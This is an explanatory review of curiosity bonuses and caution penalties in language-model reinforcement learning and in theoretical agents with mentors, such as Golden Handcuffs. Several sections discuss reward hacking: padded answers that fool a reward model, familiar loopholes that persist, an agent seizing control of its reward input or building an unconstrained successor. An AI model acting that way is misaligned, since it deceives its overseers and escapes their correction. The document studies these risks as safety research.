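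## Language models rewarded, then penalised, for unfamiliar answers

To give a language model a novelty bonus, designers need to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They can't count how often the model has given it, because a long answer almost never appears twice word for word. *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration) tried counting similar answers instead. It represented each answer as a list of numbers from the model's internal state, sorted the lists into buckets, and gave a larger bonus to answers in rarer buckets. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring buckets, so the counts were little help in telling new ideas from old ones.

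### A bonus for surprising answers

The team then rewarded the model for answers it had been unlikely to give. They measured an answer's surprise as the average of −ln(p) over its words, where p is the probability the model gave to each word. This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The surprise is 0.11 if every word had a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if every word had a probability of 50%.

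A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. With the settings the team used, the total reward is

reward + ω × (surprise or 1/3, whichever is smaller)

where ω is the weight on the bonus. These are the totals when ω is 1:

| | Every word at 90% | Every word at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| Wrong answer | −0.89 | −0.67 |

The reward is highest for surprising correct answers and lowest for confident wrong ones. An entropy bonus can't make this distinction, because it depends on how the model's probability is spread across its options, not on which word it picked. The cap of 1/3 ensures that a surprising wrong answer never earns more than a correct one.

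The cap gives less protection when all the answers to a question are wrong. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal on such a question. With the bonus, suppose seven wrong answers receive −0.89 and a more surprising one receives −0.67. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the surprising answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as one correct answer among eight would. Lowering ω to 0.01 shrinks the difference in reward to 0.002, but the advantage is still 2.65. On questions where the answers are all right or all wrong, the bonus would therefore keep nearly its full effect until ω reached zero. This is an inference from the two formulas, not a result from the paper.

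It might help to explain why the staircase schedule, which ends the bonus abruptly, worked better than gradual fades. The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters under four schedules and averaged its accuracy over four sets of maths problems:

| Weight on the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falling in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
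| Staircase | 50.6% |

A bonus that never decreased brought no gain on average, and the model's entropy kept fluctuating. None of the schedules made the bonus's weight negative.

The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. In ordinary training, this gap was present early on but shrank and eventually vanished. The team's main runs used the staircase schedule. If this run did too, the gap remained after the bonus was removed.

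*CDE* also describes a bonus that fades without a schedule. Several value estimators learn from different parts of the data, and the model receives a larger bonus when they disagree. Their average disagreement fell steadily during training and was higher on question sets the model had not trained on. With four estimators, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.5%.

### Surprising words and new ideas

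A model can make its words surprising without having a new idea. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can inflate a word-level novelty score by writing incoherent text. They list several bonuses that judge whole answers instead, but note that nobody has compared the various methods on the same tests.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, designed a bonus for whole answers. They average the model's internal state over all the words of an answer, which gives a list of numbers, h. They then compare it with the lists for the other answers to the same question. The bonus is proportional to

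hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where Σ summarises the directions in which the group's lists point. Suppose seven of eight answers have identical lists and the eighth points in a completely different direction. If all the lists have length 1 and a small stabilising constant in Σ is also 1, each of the seven scores 1/8 and the eighth scores 1/2. Sorting lists into buckets discards small differences between them, which may be why similar raw material worked here and failed for the *CDE* team.

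A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus did as well with 80 attempts at a maths competition as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256. It also avoided the loss of coverage that ordinary training often causes. Its answers were much less likely under the untrained model, so it was not just rewording familiar ones.

However, the formula compares an answer only with others from the same batch. A method the model has used many times still earns the bonus if it is rare among the current answers. The bonus therefore rewards variety more directly than novelty, and it won't disappear as the model gains experience.

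Models that act in an environment can instead earn a bonus for reaching new situations. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, trained a model on simulated school science experiments. In one task, the model had to turn on a red light bulb but started in a hallway without one. When trained with ordinary GRPO, it kept trying to focus on the missing bulb instead of looking in other rooms.

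EMPO² adds a bonus of 1/n, where n is the number of similar situations in the agent's records. After 100 similar situations the bonus is 0.01, while a bonus of 1/√n would still be 0.1. Policy entropy stayed higher with the bonus than without it. The model also writes a one-sentence tip after each attempt and can consult its tips in later attempts. Some training updates leave the tips out so that the model learns to do the task without them.

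On a scale from −100 to 100, the untrained model averaged −61.3, GRPO raised this to 33.2, and EMPO² reached 75.9. EMPO² also raised the success rate on a shopping website from 66.1% to 76.9%. EMPO² differs from GRPO in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty bonus. The final model had no tips during testing, so it retained some of what it had learned with their help, although no later training worked against that learning.

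### Optimism that leads back to the start

For many questions, no program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback deals with these in rounds:

1. People look at pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair.
2. A reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, learns to score the chosen answers above the rejected ones.
3. The language model trains to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually its own earlier version.
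4. The updated model writes new pairs of answers for people to compare.

If the language model almost never gives the best answer, that answer may never come up for comparison. Several research teams have tried to solve this by making the reward model optimistic. They train it to fit people's choices and also to maximise the best result the language model could achieve in step 3. They hope it will then rate untried answers favourably when their quality is uncertain.

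Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this formula doesn't work as intended. With reverse KL divergence, the usual measure of distance from the reference model, the bonus has no effect on the policy because the reward model can satisfy it by adding the same amount to every answer's score. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 can become 7, 6 and 5. The ranking and the gaps are unchanged, so the language model learns the same policy.

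Under several other distance measures, the bonus pulls the model back towards its reference. With one of them, forward KL divergence, the bonus amounts to averaging ln(new probability / reference probability) over the reference model's answers. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and training has moved the policy to 50% each. The bonus is then

0.9 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.37

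If the policy returns to 90% and 10%, the bonus rises to zero, its maximum. Using this formula for the exploring phase of a reversal schedule would penalise novelty from the start.

The earlier methods often worked anyway, because their designers replaced the exact formula with approximations that do encourage exploration. Li and colleagues propose a corrected family of bonuses that includes these approximations. In one version, training lowers the probability of answers that the reference model often gives, which leaves more probability for the rest. They apply the bonus only to answers that lost a comparison, so that it doesn't suppress the preferred ones.

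They trained a Mistral model for three rounds and measured how often its answers beat the starting model's. Without a bonus it won 78.4% of the time, and they report the same figure with the uncorrected bonus, as their proof predicts. With three versions of the corrected bonus it won between 79.7% and 81.0% of the time, and with the best earlier method it won 79.7%. With another distance measure, the uncorrected bonus lowered the win rate from 72.7% to 71.5%, while the corrected versions raised it to at least 74.0%.

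The gains were larger when good answers were rare. In another test, Li and colleagues removed the maths questions that a model could solve within two attempts and trained it on the remaining 12,000. The average pass@16 on three sets of problems was 56.9% without the bonus and about 62% to 63% with it.

This kind of training applies both a bonus and a penalty for moving away from the reference model at the same time. A designer could turn this into a reversal schedule by weakening the bonus and strengthening the penalty in later rounds, but these experiments did not use such a schedule.

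### A penalty for atypical answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a different team from the one that studied entropy subtracts a curiosity signal instead of adding it (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026). They work with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the system outputs the one a reward model scores highest. Increasing N improves accuracy at first but then lowers it, because the reward model is reasonably accurate on typical answers but overrates some unusual ones, and a larger pool contains more of those.

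Their method, called caution, has four steps:

1. The language model writes ordinary answers to practice questions.
2. A predictor network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal state for each of these answers.
3. For a new answer, the squared error of the predictor is the penalty.
4. The system subtracts the penalty, multiplied by a weight, from the reward model's score and outputs the answer with the highest result.

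This method is close to random network distillation, but it subtracts the predictor's error from the reward instead of adding it. The predictor learns to copy part of the reward model instead of a random network, and the researchers train it once and then leave it fixed.

They trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it on new GSM8K problems and two less familiar sets. MATH-500 contains harder maths, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the accuracy with 512 answers per question, with the best accuracy at any number of answers in brackets:

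| How the system chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the less familiar sets, the combined score did better than the reward model alone but worse than the penalty alone. The reward model was so misleading there that ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer worked better. Yu and colleagues conclude that the penalty needs more weight when the reward model is less reliable, but a designer may not know in advance when that is.

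Some of the gain comes from formatting. The model was supposed to mark its final answer with four hash signs, but some long answers that didn't do this still scored highly. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and badly formatted. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place. Demoting such answers is useful, but the ten-point gain on GSM8K overstates how well the method detects bad reasoning.

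The choice of networks also affects the results. When the predictor copied a random network, accuracy with 512 answers did not exceed 74.9% at any penalty weight, compared with 81.0% when it copied the reward model. Rezaeifar and colleagues had similar trouble with random features in simulated control tasks. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's internal state more accurately but gave slightly worse results, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the predictors generalising too well.

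The method of Tuyls and colleagues can also choose among finished answers without training the model, but it picks a varied subset, which a program then checks. For one model, this made checking over 50% more efficient on four sets of problems. Choosing unusual answers makes sense there because the program can identify a correct one. A reward model may score an unusual answer too highly, which is a reason to choose typical ones.

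Caution doesn't change the language model's weights, so the old behaviour returns as soon as designers stop using the penalty. To make caution the final phase of a reversal schedule, designers would have to train the model on the penalised scores, which Yu and colleagues did not do.

### When a reward hack becomes typical

None of these studies trains one language model on a novelty bonus and then on a novelty penalty. The nearest case may be DACE, a method in the survey by Yang and colleagues that penalises confidence on difficult problems and rewards it on easy ones. If the method updates its estimates of difficulty as the model improves, it could penalise confidence on a problem early in training and reward it later. But confidence differs from familiarity, and the switch would depend on the difficulty of each problem rather than on the stage of training.

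There is reason to expect a curiosity bonus to weaken a penalty like caution. Yu and colleagues prove that their penalty helps in a simplified setting where the reward model scores typical answers correctly and misjudges only atypical ones. A bonus phase could break this assumption. Suppose the bonus leads a model to try padding its answers with impressive but empty steps, and the reward model scores the padded answers too highly. Training then makes padding common. If the designers then train the predictor on the model's current answers, the predictor learns to predict padded answers, and the penalty for padding shrinks.

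The following example is an inference with invented numbers. It assumes a penalty of 0.1/√s, where s is the share of the predictor's training answers of the same kind.

| | Honest answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Share before the bonus phase | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Score minus penalty | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Share after the bonus phase | 60% | 40% |
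| Penalty | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Score minus penalty | 0.87 | 1.44 |

The system chooses the honest answer if the predictor was trained before the bonus phase, and the padded one if it was trained afterwards. With these numbers, the system chooses the padded answer once about 2% of the predictor's training answers are padded, a much smaller share than most people would call typical.

Like the familiar loophole in the earlier example, padding could then also beat a better method that the model has rarely used.

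One remedy is to train the predictor only on answers from before the bonus phase. Padding then keeps its penalty of 1.00, but so does any good method that was equally rare at the time. If such a method scores 1.5, the penalty reduces its score to 0.50, below that of the ordinary honest answer. The designers would then lose much of the benefit of the bonus phase. They can't use a measure of familiarity to distinguish a discovery from a hack when both were equally rare before the bonus phase and equally common after it.

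The argument holds only if the reward overrates the hack, since otherwise training won't make it common. If a program checks the final answer, padding alone earns nothing, though the model could still exploit a flaw in the program. Ordinary training on a faulty reward can also make a hack typical, but a novelty bonus makes the model more likely to find a rare one.

Correcting the reward model addresses the problem more directly. In the training loop that Li and colleagues describe, each round adds new comparisons of the model's latest answers. If people notice that padded answers are empty, the reward model can learn to score them lower, even if they have become common. The experiments, however, used another reward model in place of human judges, so a hack that fooled both reward models would have gone uncorrected.

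## A theoretical agent that becomes averse to novelty

Several theorists have asked how an agent should explore when it can't rule out fatal accidents. Their agents are mathematical definitions, and no computer could run the most general ones exactly, but the theorists can prove what exploration and caution lead to.

### Why an agent that tries everything comes to harm

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always return to an earlier situation and so recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption. Their environment can follow any probabilities that a program can compute, may contain traps, and never restarts.

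They study "asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected future reward in every such environment must eventually approach the best that any policy could achieve from the same position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it if no policy could get out.

Even so, asymptotic optimality forces the agent to try everything. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button ten times without benefit and never presses it again. Now imagine a second world, identical to the real one except that the eleventh press brings maximum reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it misses the maximum reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that meets the standard in every world must therefore press again. The same argument applies to every later press, and to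 any other plan that a program can specify, as long as the opportunity keeps coming back.

The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found such a way could reasonably stop looking. According to Cohen and colleagues, all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even without this assumption.

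Now suppose one of the available plans destroys the agent 1% of the time. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If opportunities to try the plan keep coming, the agent will keep trying it and is certain to be destroyed eventually. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer reach anything dangerous.

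An agent that explores less and less still has the problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had earlier introduced an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. There is only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring falls to zero, but too slowly for exploration ever to end. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 7 times on average in the first 1,000 steps and 14 times in the first million, and the total grows without limit.

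A novelty bonus that fades slowly could therefore still lead an agent to try everything. The theorem does not apply to a reversal schedule that ends exploration permanently, but under such a schedule the agent is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Both points are inferences, because the theorem is about agents' behaviour, not how designers reward them.

An agent that simply maximises expected reward may stop exploring even without a schedule. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that it will ever give one drops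 to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the action starts giving a reward at step 101.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' own solution is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor can be a human or a program that the designers consider safe, and it doesn't have to be good at the task. Mentee hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. When it acts itself, it maximises expected reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing over control falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

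The experiments used an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

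This makes only the exploration safe. When Mentee chooses its own actions, it can still choose a disastrous one because it wrongly predicts a high reward.

### How good rewards become handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this gap by making the agent pessimistic about the unfamiliar. It starts from AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate and gives each one a starting weight that halves with every additional bit in its description. It updates these weights as evidence comes in and picks the plan with the highest expected reward.

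Ebtekar and Cohen change the range of rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of the environments that the agent considers possible can also give a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. The agent has to take this possibility into account, although it never receives −L.

Suppose L is 99 and the agent has a single decision to make. It can take a familiar action with a certain reward, or try a new scheme that pays 1.0 unless it leads to −99. If the chance of −99 is p, the scheme is worth 1 − 100p:

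| Chance of −99 | Value of the new scheme | Agent sure of 0.9 | Agent sure of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in 1,000 | 0.95 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.80 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.00 | Rejects | Rejects |

The agent that is sure of 0.9 rejects the scheme once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 1,000, because it has only 0.1 to gain. The agent that is sure of 0.2 accepts a chance of up to 8 in 1,000. With an L of 9,999, both limits would be a hundred times lower.

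Unlike agents trained on a risk schedule, this agent maximises the plain average of rewards throughout. It becomes cautious because it grows more confident that familiar actions will keep yielding high rewards. If those rewards dropped, it would accept more risk again. At the start, any action might lead to −99, so it has no safe option and needs someone else to act.

### When a mentor takes over

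The agent has one or more mentors. At each step t, it follows this procedure:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a longer turn, the mentor continues.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the value of its best plan, as a weighted average of future rewards. If the value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer turn of ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.
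4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent follows its best plan.

With L at 99, a plan's value drops to −1 if it has a 2% chance of giving a reward of −99 forever, even if every other outcome gives the maximum reward. The agent hands over only if every plan looks at least this bad, because the rule depends on the value of the best plan. If only some plans look this bad, the agent picks a different one.

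The random turns in step 3 serve another purpose. They let the agent see what the mentors can achieve, including strategies it would never have tried. The turns become rarer but longer. With γ at 0.99, the schedule works out as follows:

| Step | Chance that a random turn starts | Length of the turn | Share of steps that mentors take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
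| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

The last column follows from the two before it and leaves out hand-overs for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the frequency with which mentors act approaches zero, but with these settings mentors would still take most of the actions after a million steps. With γ at 0.9, their share at that point would be 19%.

The agent also learns to do at least as well as its best mentor nearly all the time. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which its prospects are worse than the mentor's by more than a small margin grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above zero. T^(2/3) is 1% of T when T is a million and 0.1% when T is a billion.

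The constants in the proof are very large, however. With L = 99, γ = 0.99, a single mentor and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound on the agent's total squared shortfall is higher than the largest possible total until about 2 × 10^19 steps. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about a lifetime of realistic length, though the agent may do far better than the bound.

A separate result shows that the average number of hand-overs for safety in step 2 over an unlimited lifetime is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the weight the agent initially gives to the true environment. With the same settings, this limit is about 686,000. The proof requires that real rewards are never negative.

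### Novelty as a short stopping rule

Ebtekar and Cohen need an exact definition of novelty to prove that the agent is safe, so they use stopping complexity, a measure from earlier work on the theory of computation. The stopping complexity of the present moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads everything the agent has done and observed, in order, and halts at exactly that moment.

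A moment is novel if this program is short. "Halt the first time the main pump switches off" is a short rule, so that moment is novel. For an ordinary moment, the shortest rule may be something like "halt at step 48,291,077", which takes more bits.

The count-based bonuses in earlier sections require the designer to decide which situations count as the same. Stopping complexity avoids that choice because it covers every pattern that a short program could detect, including some irrelevant ones. Step 1,000,000 is easier to describe than step 48,291,077, so it counts as more novel even if nothing unusual happens then.

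The agent is cautious because of possible worlds it can't rule out. For any event that has never happened, there is a possible world that matches all the agent's experience so far but gives a reward of −L forever once the event occurs. The simpler the event, the shorter the world's description and the greater its weight. If the agent gives this world a probability of 1 in 1,000 when the event occurs, the value of its best plan is at most 1 − (L + 1)/1,000. If L is at least 1,999, that value is −1 or lower, and a mentor takes over.

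The proof that agents must try everything uses the same reasoning, except that the untried action might bring the maximum reward forever rather than the minimum, so the agent has to try it instead of avoiding it.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own plans never trigger an event before a mentor has done so, provided that L is at least 2^(K + C). K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. The designers don't have to list the events they fear or even know how to describe them. If a mentor's action triggers such an event for the first time, a mentor also chooses the next action and can take precautions, such as shutting the agent down.

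Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the L that the agent needs to protect against it, so an event with a 100-bit description needs an L of at least 10^30. The drawback is that the limit on safety hand-overs grows in proportion to L, and the main term in the performance bound grows roughly with the square of L.

### A rival to reversal schedules

The Golden Handcuffs agent never receives a novelty bonus, so b(t), in the notation used for reversal schedules, is never above zero. The mentors explore and the agent learns from the results, so it has no early phase that could teach it to prefer novelty. Like the two-policy method for robots, the design separates the explorer from the policy that exploits, but here exploration continues for as long as the agent runs.

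Whether this is better than a reversal schedule depends largely on what the mentors know. The agent can outperform them by making better use of what it has seen, but it can't be the first to do something simple and new. In the earlier example of the wall and the apple, if every mentor climbs over the wall and L is large enough, the agent would never go under it. A curious agent in a simulator could find that shorter route at no risk.

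Cohen and colleagues mention a human parallel in support of exploring early. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Meanwhile, the child learns enough to judge later which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

The theory is little help in predicting whether a taste for novelty would persist. An idealised agent replans at every step from what it currently knows. If a designer gave it a novelty bonus for 1,000 steps and then removed the bonus, its later actions would depend on what it had learned and where it had ended up, not on a leftover habit. But a neural network stores its policy in weights that the earlier rewards shaped, and Ebtekar and Cohen's proofs don't cover that case.

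### The earlier pessimistic agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent simplifies a design by Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent collects possible worlds, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across these worlds. They based this on an optimistic agent by Sunehag and Hutter, which plans for the best case. A designer could in principle turn the optimistic agent into the pessimistic one by replacing a maximum with a minimum, but Cohen and Hutter don't study an agent that switches partway through its life.

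To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent randomly draws one possible world and one possible description of the mentor's behaviour, in proportion to their probabilities. The mentor acts if, in that world, it would beat the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero for every plan.

| | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Worst case among the most probable worlds | Average over worlds that may pay −L |
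| Performance | Eventually matches one mentor, at an unknown rate | Matches the best of several mentors, at a known rate |
| Avoids being first to trigger an event | With high probability, if β is close enough to 1 | Always, if L is large enough |
| Does the required setting depend on the true environment? | Yes | No |

β may have to be very close to 1. The chance that Cohen and Hutter's agent triggers an event first is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the starting weight of the world in which that event ends all reward. If w is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to keep this bound at 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, so that the agent gives the true world more weight by the time it begins to act.

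The paper also gives an example in which the agent diverges from its mentor. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. This improves performance, because the agent exploits a pattern that its mentor ignores.

The same example shows a gap in the safety guarantee. A mentor acting alone would probably never make an outside observer 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that this event is certain to happen once the agent is choosing, but also that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not take the step that completes an unprecedented event. Both can be true only if the mentor usually completes it. The agent's earlier choices bring the sequence close to the 99% threshold, and then an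 ordinary coin flip by the mentor pushes it past. This explanation combines their two theorems, but they don't give it themselves. It suggests that a mentor who is safe alone may not be safe when taking over a situation that the agent has created.

### The designers' reservations

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this last problem in general terms. They note that their guarantees depend on the mentors never causing a bad event, even though each mentor inherits the results of others' actions.

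They state several other limitations. The agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to do anything that takes more skill than its mentors have. It might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor that then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Nobody has tested whether some value of L gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance in real tasks. The agent is also not computable. Cohen and Hutter's version can restrict itself to events that a program can recognise quickly, but it is still very slow.

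Any practical version would therefore have to replace the ideal predictor with a learned approximation. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that a learned model can predict perfectly in every situation that occurs in training and still be wrong in others, because the training objective doesn't constrain its predictions there. An agent that plans with such a model is drawn to situations where the model's predictions are too favourable. The Golden Handcuffs agent is especially vulnerable to such errors because its caution depends on small probabilities of disaster in unfamiliar situations.

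A large L makes small errors more serious. For total rewards between 0 and 1, Suwandi bounds the error in a plan's estimated value. One part of the bound is the probability of reaching situations that the plan visits more than c times as often as training did. The other part is √(ln 2 × c × η/2), where η measures the model's prediction error in bits. If c is 10 and η is 0.01, the second part is 0.19. The Golden Handcuffs agent with L = 99 has a reward range 100 times as wide, which would raise the second part to 19. The hand-over threshold is only 2 below the highest possible value, so an error of that size could easily hide the need for a mentor.

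Suwandi derives a more cautious threshold that makes an approximate agent hand over whenever the ideal agent would. But Suwandi also shows with a counterexample that an approximate agent that hands over at exactly the right moments may still fail to avoid the events that the ideal agent avoids, because it chooses its own actions between hand-overs.

### When the familiar is flawed

Like a novelty penalty, the handcuffs can keep an agent using a familiar loophole. Suppose the loophole reliably yields a reward of 0.95, while an honest method would yield 1.0 but seems to have a 2 in 1,000 chance of yielding −99 instead. The agent values the honest method at 0.80, so it keeps using the loophole. No safety hand-over takes place, because 0.95 is far above −1.

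Either the mentors or the designers can get the agent to abandon the loophole. If the mentors use the honest method during their random turns, the agent gradually becomes surer that the method is harmless, and switches to it once its estimate of the chance of disaster falls below 1 in 2,000. This works only if the honest method earns more measured reward than the loophole. Otherwise the designers have to correct the reward, as with a reward hack that has become typical of a language model's answers. If they lower the loophole's reward to 0.2, the agent prefers the honest method at once, even at an estimated risk of 2 in 1,000.

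The guarantee against unprecedented events makes it harder for a loophole to become familiar, but it weakens with repetition. Ebtekar and Cohen's formula also covers the nth time that an event occurs. The agent's own plans can't cause that occurrence unless n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L/2^(K + C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum needed for the first occurrence, the protection covers the first 36 occurrences and may end with the 37th. After that, the agent is free to repeat whatever its mentors have done that often, if doing so increases its reward.

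Cohen and Hutter give an informal argument that pessimism would also discourage an agent from taking control of its own reward. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on the number someone types on a keyboard. Taking over the keyboard would earn a high reward in the second case but a low one in the first. A pessimistic agent plans for the worse case, so it leaves the keyboard alone. This works only while both explanations fit the evidence. If the agent has often received high rewards from dissatisfied operators, the first explanation becomes implausible, and the agent no longer has a reason to hold back.

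### When the mentors are flawed

The agent measures its mentors by reward. If one mentor exploits a loophole and the others do the job properly, the one exploiting it may well count as the best, and the performance guarantee then requires the agent to match that mentor's performance. The agent could also make a mentor's occasional lapse routine. In the coin example, the mentor picks heads half the time, and the agent picks it more often because heads earns more reward. Similarly, if a mentor gets more reward by cutting a corner on 1% of tasks, the agent might learn to cut it on most of them.

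Adding mentors makes the agent more capable, because it can learn from the best of them, but less safe, because its safeguard against causing an event ends once any mentor has caused that event. If each of ten mentors independently has a 1% chance of ever causing a particular accident, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%.

The mentors' random turns become rare but never stop, for the same reason that Inq never stops exploring. If a mentor has a fixed chance of causing a disaster on each turn, even one in a million, it will eventually cause one. The design will therefore meet the same fate as the agents that try everything unless its mentors' risk is zero or falls quickly enough as they gain experience.

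## Whether early dispositions survive later training

A neural network might keep seeking novelty after its designers remove the bonus, unlike an idealised agent that replans at every step. Most of the arguments about this predate the relevant experiments, which concern other habits, such as following safety rules or exploiting flaws in a test.

### The proposal to switch curiosity off

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI systems that would learn somewhat like brains, has suggested something close to a fading novelty bonus. He expects designers to write a curiosity drive into the reward function of a very capable AI, since researchers already do this for games like Montezuma's Revenge and the drive is probably essential early in training. But he thinks it would be bad for the finished AI to want to satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. In his example,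 an AI finds him in a burning house and is torn between saving him and learning what people say and do when they are on fire.

Byrnes thinks designers could plausibly switch the drive off once the AI is intelligent enough, without making it less capable. The AI would still gather information whenever this helped with its other goals, just as people read a very dull book when it will help them do something they want.

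One commenter replied that situations change, and that an AI without curiosity might fail to notice a fire hose or a hot floor. Byrnes answered that a programmer doesn't need to give a chess program an innate drive to protect its queen, because the program can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad, as AlphaZero did. Similarly, a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn that it needs to keep looking for new information. The comparison is weaker for rare emergencies, because AlphaZero could learn from losing its queen in many games, while a rescuer may get only one chance.

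In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares distinguishes between curiosity as something people enjoy for its own sake, as a drive that evolution gave them, and as useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and working on it until it makes sense. He argues that an AI probably needs the behaviours to do anything difficult, but won't necessarily value curiosity for its own sake.

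Readers of that essay disagreed about whether an AI needs a curiosity drive while it is learning. One granted that a superintelligent AI could produce curious behaviour by planning, but asked how it would become that intelligent. Curiosity drives supply extra reward during learning, so this reader expects powerful AIs to have them unless designers work hard to avoid it. Another reader argued that AIs may not need the drive even during learning. A large group of agents could pool their experience while each agent stuck to a single hypothesis about the world until it succeeded or failed. The group would explore without any member being curious, so designers would have no drive to switch off.

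Under the proposal, designers can immediately remove curiosity from the reward function, but that change alone doesn't erase what the AI has already learned from it.

A later essay by Byrnes, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, distinguishes learning that changes knowledge from learning that changes desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda is the first kind. Trying a new activity and enjoying it is the second, because it creates a desire to do it again. On this view, removing the curiosity reward stops it from creating new desires, but later rewards still have to weaken the existing ones.

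The essay also discusses stopping the second kind of learning at some point, so that the AI doesn't discover and exploit every error in its reward function. Byrnes considers stopping after a fixed time too crude and offers no elegant solution. Under a reversal schedule, if designers stopped updating the AI's desires when they removed the curiosity reward, the AI would keep whatever taste for novelty it had. If they continued, they could train that taste away, but the AI would have longer to learn reward hacking. Applying the essay to reversal schedules is an inference, although the essay does say that a curiosity drive makes misalignment worse.

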